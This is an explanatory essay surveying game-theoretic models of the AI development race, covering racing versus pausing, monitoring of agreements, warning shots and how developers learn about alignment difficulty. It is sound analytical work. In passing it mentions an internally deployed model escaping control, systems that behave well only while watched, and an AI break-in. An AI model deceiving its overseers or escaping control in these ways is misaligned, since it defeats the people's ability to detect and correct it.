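Harder alignment makes the race more dangerous in every column, but in the pause model, higher risk made mutual restraint easier. Both effects can occur together, because hard alignment also makes caution a greater disadvantage while a rival is still racing. A developer that becomes convinced alignment is hard may therefore want a treaty more but spend less on safety until it has one.

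Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With µ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, and from 42 to 67 per cent when they know everyone's. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

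### Why knowing more can raise the danger

In the table, the race is never safer when teams know more, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows nothing about its own strength can't tell whether it needs to take risks, so it takes fewer. They thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.

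The last two columns differ because the two kinds of danger arise at different rates. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner has to be weak, which happens only when every team is weak. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the winner can be reckless if the top two teams are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

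But this ranking depends on enmity. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 42 per cent when they know every team's. Teams that know no one's capabilities, including their own, are still safest, with a 0 per cent chance of disaster.

It also depends on how much luck is involved. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this by adding a decisiveness parameter, m, that sets how reliably a higher score wins. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 10. As m becomes very large, the model approaches the 2013 model.

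More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety slightly then greatly improves the odds of winning. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Two states that find they are close have little reason to cut corners if luck will decide the race, and a state that finds it is far behind competes less. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, and that secrecy is safer near the finish, when everyone knows what has to be done.

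The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite fit their model only loosely. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the build-up, but the two countries were competing to build more of a known weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues elsewhere distinguish from a race for a new technology. They use the case as an illustration and don't test the model against a larger set of races.

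These results do not necessarily count against the inspections that an assurance game needs, because inspectors would mainly have to find out whether a rival had stopped. The danger here comes from learning how close a rival is while both are still racing, so an inspection that revealed a rival's capabilities without stopping its work could do harm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level count, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems. They treat overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' levels. The more weight the loser's level has, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state's own care protects it less and so each takes less care. In the pause model, a second source of danger could persuade a state to drop out. States can't drop out in this model, so sharing responsibility for safety only makes them less careful.

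### When disaster is no worse than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues assign a value of 0 to a disaster and also to a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum of 1. They leave aside higher enmities, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. At maximum enmity, a team that expects defeat therefore loses nothing by risking disaster, and it would prefer a 99 per cent chance of disaster and a 1 per cent chance of winning to certain defeat.

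Lower values of e describe people who think extinction is far worse than losing. Somebody always finishes the race in this model, so only the relative sizes of the three payoffs matter. Rescaling the running example so that W = 10 becomes 1 and D = −100 becomes 0 turns L = −4 into 0.87, which is an enmity of about 0.13. With two teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster then falls from 33 to 11 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities, and from 42 to 6 per cent when they know each other's too, so public knowledge is now safer. The warning about too much information therefore applies most strongly to rivals who see little difference between losing and extinction.

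In the model, some team always builds the AI, even when enmity is low. The model can show how a race affects the care teams take, but not whether they would agree to stop.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also limits the loss from a disaster to the prize. In its evolutionary model, a population of developers copies whichever behaviour is earning the most. Each developer can always follow safety precautions, never follow them, or start safely and then copy the other developer's last move. Unsafe developers work faster by a factor s (a speed here, not a safety level), but they run a private risk, p, of a setback that wipes out their own winnings.

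In a short race for a large prize, an unsafe developer finishes s times as fast as a safe one but loses the prize with probability p. Two developers of the same kind split the prize, so a safe pair does better than an unsafe pair only when p exceeds 1 − 1/s. When the kinds mix, a safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, with both payoffs multiplied by s(1 − p) to account for its speed and risk. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, safe behaviour spreads only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

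For developers who work 50 per cent faster by cutting corners, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though they would all do better if everyone were safe. Below 33 per cent, unsafe behaviour spreads and leaves them better off, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation in this range could reduce welfare.

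Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average winnings, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. A company that loses only its winnings may accept a 30 per cent chance of ruin that would be unacceptable to people outside the race. Han and colleagues report that the results do not change when the racers share the setback, but this version also leaves out everyone else. The model is useful mainly for showing that safety can become best for the group of developers at a far lower risk than the one at which individual developers choose it.

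*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely, as adding teams usually does in the 2013 model. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, like the two developers who race at a 20 per cent risk in the running example. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

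Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more computing power can make the result safer because each firm can also put more resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. The economists also find that if one firm could credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals would slow down too.

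In an earlier paper, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), Polborn reaches a different result about the number of competitors. He finds that the danger comes from having at least two, and that adding more makes them less reckless. Players who value the prize differently still end up equally reckless, and the most reckless of them determines which levels of recklessness can last. If that holds for AI, a cautious developer can't bring the others down to its own level of risk by caring more.

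### Frontrunner and laggard

Roussel and colleagues start from the 2013 model but let states either race or pause. Pausing is completely safe, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be any number of times larger. The winner's advantage runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the loser gets nothing. The frontrunner is more likely to win when both states do the same thing, but either state improves its odds of winning by racing while its rival pauses.

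The remaining input, which they call technological uncertainty, sets how much luck affects which state builds superintelligence first. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness. They present it as doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always succeeds.

A state's choice depends on whether the cost of catastrophe is above two thresholds, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races. Let r be the risk from racing, A the winner's advantage, σ the uncertainty and q the rival's chance of winning when both do the same thing. Then:

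- a state pauses if its rival pauses when the cost is at least (A/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1
- a state pauses if its rival races when the cost is at least ((1 − r)A/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1

Here e is the base of natural logarithms rather than enmity. Plotted against the size of the frontrunner's lead, the formulas give four curves, two for each state, which divide the possibilities into four "worlds". With r = 0.15, A = 1 and σ = 0.1, the boundaries are as follows, with the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

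| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Preemption: both race | Trust: each pauses if the other does | Subversion: only the laggard races | Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Trust is an assurance game. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but also covers other games. In the last row, for example, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, and races only because the laggard will race anyway. Subversion has no counterpart among the five symmetric games. In Subversion, the frontrunner is so likely to win that it prefers to be safe, and the laggard uses the opportunity to try to overtake it.

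A pause is much easier to sustain when luck plays a larger part in the race. If σ doubles to 0.2, evenly matched rivals can sustain a mutual pause once catastrophe is 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, and each pauses whatever the other does once it is 2.2 times as bad. If instead the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9.

All these figures are low partly because two states that pause here still reach superintelligence, with the same odds as before and no danger, so they lose nothing by pausing together. In the simple pause model, where nobody builds anything, the figure was about 5.7 for the same risk. The paper's case for a moratorium is a case for careful development that is certain to end safely. Someone who doubts that any amount of care would be enough should expect a higher threshold.

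### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. They report that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51.4 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of the most serious kind of disaster, and the estimate in an earlier survey was a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

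The 15 per cent is not one of these numbers, nor is it calculated from them. The share of researchers who give at least 10 per cent is not a probability, but it suggests that the typical answer was near 10 per cent. The 31 per cent includes outcomes that are merely bad. The paper describes its 15 per cent as evidence-based and adds that the surveys are very uncertain. It is a reasonable choice from a range of roughly 5 to 30 per cent, but it's hard to call it more than that. The surveys also cover the whole danger of the transition to superintelligence, whereas the model's 15 per cent is only the danger that a pause would remove.

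The results depend on the risk chosen. For level rivals with the other inputs unchanged, a mutual pause becomes possible when a catastrophe is 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good if the risk is 5 per cent, 1.6 times if it is 15 per cent, and 0.6 times if it is 30 per cent. But the threshold for pausing while the rival races rises with the risk, from 5.2 to 8.9 to about 21. It rises because the model ties speed to risk, so a racer who takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost. A higher risk therefore makes a pause easier to agree on, but gives a state that suspects its rival of cheating more reason to race.

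### Why the laggard is harder to restrain

Both thresholds rise with the rival's chance of winning. The laggard has the stronger rival, so catastrophe has to look worse for the laggard to pause than for the leader to pause.

In the case where the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, racing alone would raise its chance of winning to 97 per cent but cause a catastrophe about 15 per cent of the time. That would be a bad choice even if catastrophe were no worse than losing. The laggard would raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone, and would cause a catastrophe less than 6 per cent of the time, because it would usually still lose. Its chance of winning would rise by nearly three times as many percentage points as the frontrunner's, with less than half the risk of catastrophe.

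A frontrunner's pause is therefore not enough, but a long lead also makes the laggard's gamble less dangerous. If the frontrunner would win 98 per cent of the time, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard causes a catastrophe only about 1 per cent of the time. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and spend part of it on safety. However, the result doesn't account for the danger of getting that far ahead, and it assumes the frontrunner would use its lead to be careful.

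In other models, a long lead is less reassuring. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the work as showing that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A state that is far behind can give up, or it can act recklessly because it has no other hope of winning. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to respond recklessly.

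Rivals can differ in how much they mind a disaster as well as in how hostile they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, by analogy with their greater care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's weaker precautions. Roussel and colleagues assume that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states, and expect that letting the two disagree about how bad it would be would change when a moratorium is rational.

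## Models in which the race unfolds and the risk is learned

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose once whether to race or pause, and they know how risky racing is. Real developers can slow down, speed up again and react to one another, and they learn about the danger as they go. In several recent models, the race unfolds over time, but in most of them the players still know the risk from the start.

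### Keeping pace with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't change. If g is 0.8, a year of safety work is enough to cover the capability a firm can build in 0.8 of a year at full speed. The hazard, or chance of disaster per year, is zero until the frontier passes the level of safety.

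Restraint in this model means going slower. Firms that "pace" let the frontier advance at speed g, along the edge of what is safe.

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth but exposes both firms to disaster. Both do at least as well by pacing when the effective hazard is at least as large as this extra growth. The effective hazard is the constant hazard under which racing forever would be worth the same as under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. If α − β is 0.1 a year, the cutoff is 0.02 a year when g is 0.8, or roughly a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, and 0.08 a year when g is 0.2.

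A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's progress continues to eat into its profit. It loses (1 − g)α of growth. Until the effective hazard exceeds this higher cutoff, racing forever remains an equilibrium, even if both firms would prefer to pace. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the cutoffs are as follows:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing is an equilibrium | Racing and pacing both are | Only pacing is |
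|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | hazard below 2% a year | 2% to 6% | above 6% |
| 0.5 | below 5% | 5% to 15% | above 15% |
| 0.2 | below 8% | 8% to 24% | above 24% |

The middle column resembles an assurance game, because what each firm should do depends on what it expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead is exactly at the level of safety. If it expects its rival to catch up and then pace alongside it, it should slow down. If it expects the rival to race forever, it should race straight away, which earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its present profit, compared with 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up.

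In the last column, a leader gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. Holding back protects the leader here, unlike in the simple pause model, because the danger depends on the leader's speed until the rival catches up.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by slowing or pausing, sometimes after racing a little further, while a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Firms that start level can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if one of them breaks the truce. The threat works whenever they do better by pacing than by racing. If the risk is low and the firms care little enough about the distant future, no threat works, and every equilibrium is a race.

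### Why harder alignment pushes both ways

Alignment can be hard in the sense that it is very dangerous for capabilities to exceed the level of safety, which raises the hazard and favours pacing. It can also be hard in the sense that safety research progresses slowly (low g), so firms that pace give up more growth. Slow safety progress also makes racing more dangerous, because the gap between capabilities and safety widens faster, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the lost growth matters at least as much. In their model, slower safety progress therefore never makes pacing easier to sustain.

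So a developer can become more worried and less willing to slow down at the same time. Suppose the firms in the table think that racing carries a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year and that g is 0.8, so pacing is possible. They then learn that alignment is harder than they thought, with a hazard of 7 per cent and a g of only 0.2. Pacing now requires a hazard of at least 8 per cent, so racing is the only equilibrium left.

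Pausing doesn't immediately make firms safe if they have already gone past the level of safety, because the systems they have built stay dangerous until safety catches up. Suppose the hazard is 5 per cent a year whenever the frontier is above the level of safety, α − β is 0.1, and the firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year. Two evenly matched firms will then pause if safety needs no more than about 3.1 years to catch up when g is 0.8, or one year when g is 0.6. When g is 0.5, they won't pause at all. Firms that wait 3.1 years still run a 14 per cent risk of disaster in the meantime. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before capability is far ahead of safety, although the danger may look less urgent then.

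### Progress a rival can't see

AI companies usually have more capable models in-house than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. The model becomes visible to rivals, profitable, and dangerous only when it is deployed. A firm that cheats on a truce can therefore build a lead before its rival notices, and the rival's response comes too late to undo it.

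If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and how short depends on how much a lead is worth. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula with g = 0.8, a constant hazard and the same 15 per cent discount rate. In the mild rivalry, an extra year of progress raises a firm's profit by 35 per cent, and a rival's extra year cuts it by 18 per cent. In the fierce rivalry, an extra year multiplies a firm's profit by 20, and a rival's extra year cuts it by more than 90 per cent. In both, α − β is 0.1, so the lower cutoff is 2 per cent.

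| Hazard | Longest lag, mild rivalry (α = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Longest lag, fierce rivalry (α = 3, β = 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 3.9 years | 2.8 months |
| 5% a year | 17 years | 7.6 months |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems, follow their research from inside. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a breach by racing, so transparency helps prevent breaches.

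The extension probably understates the case for openness because it assumes that a model does no harm until its developer releases it. A model that a company uses only internally could also escape control.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about waiting. In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The chance that it is aligned, π, rises with time spent on safety research, but more slowly as the research goes on. The state that deploys first pays a cost, I. If the system is aligned, that state wins a prize, V, and the other state gets a share of it, S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system isn't aligned, both states suffer a catastrophe.

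Suppose π is 0.9, the cost is 1, each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets nothing. Since the follower suffers any catastrophe too, deploying first is better than following whenever 0.9 × V is more than 1, or V is above 1.1. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if 0.9 × V is more than 1 + 0.1 × 100, or V is above 12.2. If V is between 1.1 and 12.2, each state hurries to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If catastrophe were ten times as bad, the top of the range would rise to 112 while the bottom stayed at 1.1.

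Economists usually expect uncertainty to make investors wait, because waiting lets them avoid an expensive mistake. In Tan's model, the fear of coming second removes this benefit.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh because the two models give a cautious player different options. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. The two states cannot both wait while safety improves, and a deployment ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, watch whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Both firms also earn profits throughout, whereas the loser in Tan's model ends up with almost nothing.

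Tan says his model describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to suit a period in which developers release better systems every few months and nobody has yet won. Tan's suits a decisive final step, if there is one. Even then, it shows only that a state has no reason to wait alone, not that two states couldn't agree to wait together.

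Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets at least 48 per cent of the prize. Alternatively, a regulator could make a state that deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the harm a catastrophe would do to one state, because it would harm both states. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral, and presents the rule as a reason to demand as much as is feasible.

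He also argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race by itself. It would persuade states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but in his model the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy. If each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, a warning shot would even make them deploy sooner. But states could also learn from a warning shot that alignment is less likely to succeed. If π falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the prize at which they rush to deploy rises from 1.1 to 1.7. This small improvement is nearly all that fear can achieve in the model.

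### How long restraint can last

Abraham and colleagues also extend their RAND model to a race with multiple rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns a return on the AI it already has. If both countries know which round will be the last, neither holds back in any round. They have no reason to hold back in the last round, so neither can credibly promise future restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If nobody knows when the race will end, each country can keep to the slower baseline pace and threaten to accelerate for good if the other ever does.

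Suppose the prizes are again 100 and 20, a careful country beats a hurried rival one time in five, and acceleration adds an expected harm of 10. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 24, which outweighs the harm, so a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. But in a race of many rounds, a country that cheats on a truce gains only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. Otherwise both countries accelerate and bear the extra danger until the end. If returns before AGI are the same at either pace, the truce holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 10/24, or 42 per cent. A round here is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, unless countries get faster at detecting cheating.

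In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a leader can halt before a follower overtakes it. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months is an assumption of the model. In the model, the leader has that long only if about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying at first. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months.

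A pause by one side can also backfire. Gan tests a rule that caps monthly risk in the leading country while the follower races. The rule makes the leader's programme safer but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down late, when capability is high, and the follower can catch up.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays fixed but their stock of chips keeps growing. A secret project would therefore catch up faster the later it began, which is what the clock in Gan's title refers to. It would take 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

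In Gan's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. A country is deterred from cheating if its chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the time available for catching a cheater shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. With Gan's numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. Mutual racing is an equilibrium throughout.

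Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates matter little. The more useful result is that a belief that alignment is very hard makes a pause more valuable but can also weaken the threat that enforces it. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with the scenario's own, an open race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than start such a race, so its threat to resume racing isn't believable and the agreement can't begin. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement is then workable until month 10.4. If racing at full speed carried a risk of only 25 per cent, the threat would be believable from the start, but the agreement would be worth so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

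### Waiting in order to learn

The players in these models never discover that the danger is greater or smaller than they thought. Stafford and colleagues' model comes closer to learning, because its states wait so they can understand a technology better. Each state gains knowledge by chance as time passes, and in every period it can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can choose the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. In the model, the more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

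They find that progress on safety can increase the overall danger. Making a powerful version somewhat safer may lead a state to deploy it instead of a weaker one. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner than mild ones because they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer has less effect on their choice.

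A developer may also wait to find out how hard the problem is. Suppose racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if alignment is hard and 2 per cent if it is easy, and a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is hard. It therefore puts the probability of catastrophe from racing, p, at 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2, or 5.8 per cent. Suppose also that in any period, existing systems cause a serious but survivable incident with probability 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy.

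With the payoffs of the running example (W = 10, L = −4, D = −100), a developer with no rivals that could finish now would expect a payoff of 3.6 from doing so. If it waits one period first, there is a 24 per cent chance of an incident. An incident would raise p to 11.5 per cent, and the developer would give up the project and get 0. Otherwise p falls to 4 per cent, and finishing is worth 5.6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.76 × 5.6, or about 4.3, which is more than the developer would expect from finishing now.

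But if there is more than about a 4.6 per cent chance that a rival will finish during that one period, the developer does better to go ahead at once. Waiting to learn has some value, contrary to what the suicide-region model implies, but a small risk of being overtaken is enough to cancel it.

### One incident, two developers

The same numbers can be used to work out how a warning shot would affect a race. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability and is easiest to follow in odds. A 10 per cent probability that alignment is hard is odds of 1 to 9. The probability of an incident is 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is not, so each incident triples the odds that it is hard.

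A worried developer starts with a 10 per cent probability that alignment is hard, and an unworried one starts with 2 per cent. The running example's thresholds of 2.9 and 9.1 per cent determine which game each developer is in.

| | Worried developer: p and game | Unworried developer: p and game |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.8%, prisoner's dilemma | 2.8%, deadlock |
| After one incident | 11.5%, assurance game | 4.2%, prisoner's dilemma |
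| After two incidents | 21%, assurance game | 7.9%, prisoner's dilemma |
| After three incidents | 30.5%, assurance game | 15.5%, assurance game |

A single incident makes the worried developer willing to stop if its rival does. The unworried one comes to prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but it would still cheat on a pause if it could. It needs three incidents before it is also willing to stop if its rival does. A developer that began at one in a thousand would need five.

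Once the threshold is crossed, further incidents also reduce how confident the worried developer must be in its rival's restraint. At 11.5 per cent, it should hold back only if it is at least 70 per cent confident that its rival will do so too. After two incidents, it needs to be only 30 per cent confident. Tan is right that a warning shot doesn't stop a player who assumes its rival will race, but it can turn a game in which restraint is impossible into one in which the players might agree to it.

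The evidence may also come too slowly. Suppose alignment is hard, so that incidents occur in 60 per cent of periods. Counting both incidents and quiet periods, the worried developer takes about three periods on average to cross into the assurance game, and the unworried one about eight. If a period is six months, the worried developer takes about a year and a half and the unworried one about four years, by which time the race might be over.

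### Quiet periods, repairs and bigger prizes

A period without an incident is also evidence. Its probability is 0.4 if alignment is hard and 0.8 if it is easy, so it halves the odds that alignment is hard. One quiet period after the incident lowers the worried developer's p from 11.5 to 7.4 per cent, which puts that developer back in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that depends on the memory of a recent incident could therefore fail because nothing else has gone wrong. A successful pause would contribute to that failure if developers mistook the calm for evidence that alignment is easy.

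They would be mistaken because a period without incidents is evidence only if an incident could have happened. If both kinds of system are equally unlikely to cause an incident while paused, the lack of incidents is no evidence either way. The same is true of systems too weak to cause serious trouble, and of systems that would behave well as long as people were watching. In each case, a long safe record should hardly change anyone's mind.

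A repair that appears to work after an incident also lowers the odds. If fixes appear to work nine times in ten when alignment is easy and five times in ten when it is hard, one success lowers the worried developer's p from 11.5 to 7.9 per cent, and the developer leaves the assurance game. But a fix can hide a symptom and leave the cause in place. If apparent success is nearly as common when alignment is hard, say eight times in ten, p falls only to 10.7 per cent and the developer stays in the assurance game. Two developers who saw the same incident and the same repair could reach different conclusions because they disagree about how often a bad repair appears to work.

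An incident may also teach developers that AI is more powerful than they had thought, as a successful break-in by an AI system would. They would then value winning more as well as fear AI more. After one incident, the worried developer's p of 11.5 per cent is above the threshold of 9.1 per cent only because W is still 10. If the incident also convinces the developer that winning is worth 13, the threshold rises to 11.5 per cent, which cancels the push towards restraint. If W rises to 15, the threshold is 13 per cent and the developer is firmly in a prisoner's dilemma again. The incidents of 2026 could therefore have pushed a developer towards restraint or away from it, depending on whether it learned more about the difficulty of controlling AI or about the value of AI.

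## Why a developer who expects alignment to be hard may still race

Two developers who see the same incident can come away with different estimates of the risk, and so with different incentives to race. Most models of the race leave this out. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same view of the risk in their model, but note that real rivals might differ, either because one knows something the other doesn't or because they draw different conclusions from the same information.

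### One worried developer and one unworried one

In the running example, suppose A puts p at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent. Surveys find many wider gaps among AI researchers. Each developer thinks its own estimate applies whether one of them races or both do. The table lists A's payoff first, and each developer calculates its payoffs from its own estimate.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
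| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −23.2, 4.5 |
| **A races** | −12, −8.8 | −17.6, −2.15 |

B's payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so B races whatever A does. A can work this out, so it only has to compare its payoffs when B races, which are −23.2 for holding back and −17.6 for racing. A gains 5.6 by racing too.

Both developers race, and both would have preferred a mutual pause. A puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five but races anyway, because it thinks stopping would not change that chance. An outsider who knew only that A was racing could not tell whether A was worried.

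A may race without being sure that B is unworried. If A puts the risk at 20 per cent, it races when it thinks there is more than a 68 per cent chance that B is unworried and will therefore race. Suppose both developers put the risk at 20 per cent, but each thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other puts it at 5 per cent. Both race, although each would hold back if it knew what the other believed. If A puts the risk at 10 per cent, it races even if it thinks there is only a 14 per cent chance that B is unworried.

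Talk of a race can create this suspicion. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

### When the rival looks more dangerous

So far A has assumed that its own system and B's would be equally dangerous. But a developer that worries about alignment will probably also think it takes more care than its rivals. Suppose A puts the risk from its own system at 20 per cent and the risk from B's at 40 per cent, and B is certain to race.

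- If A holds back, B wins, and A expects 0.6 × (−4) − 0.4 × 100 = −42.4.
- If A races and wins, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.
- If A races and loses, it expects −42.4 again.
- A wins half the time, so racing is worth the average of −12 and −42.4, which is −27.2.

A now gains 15.2 by racing, up from 5.6. The extra 9.6 comes from the chance that a safer system is built instead of a more dangerous one. Someone who didn't care which developer won, but accepted A's estimates, would also want A to race, because racing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 30 per cent.

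The result changes if A's entry makes everyone hurry. Suppose it adds 15 percentage points to both risks, making them 35 and 55 per cent. Winning is then worth 0.65 × 10 − 35 = −28.5 to A, and losing is worth 0.45 × (−4) − 55 = −56.8. The average is −42.65, slightly worse than the −42.4 A would get by staying out.

A's gain disappears when its entry adds about 14.8 points to both risks. The public benefit disappears sooner, at 10 points, because the average risk with two racers is then 40 per cent, the same as with B alone. Between 10 and 14.8 points, A does better by racing because it also wants to win, even though by its own estimates it makes catastrophe more likely.

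### The argument that the careful should lead

OpenAI and Anthropic have both justified building advanced AI in roughly this way. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit, it wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good or harm and that it was hard to predict when it would arrive. It said that when such AI did arrive, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interests.

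OpenAI's 2018 Charter said the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of AGI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

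That pledge fits a developer that cares mainly about whether the winner is careful. If A valued B's safe win as highly as its own, it would gain nothing by racing against an equally careful B. In the running example, A gains 5.6 from such a race, so keeping the pledge would mean giving up that gain.

The companies also say that being near the front improves their safety research. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but that safety had to progress faster relative to capability.

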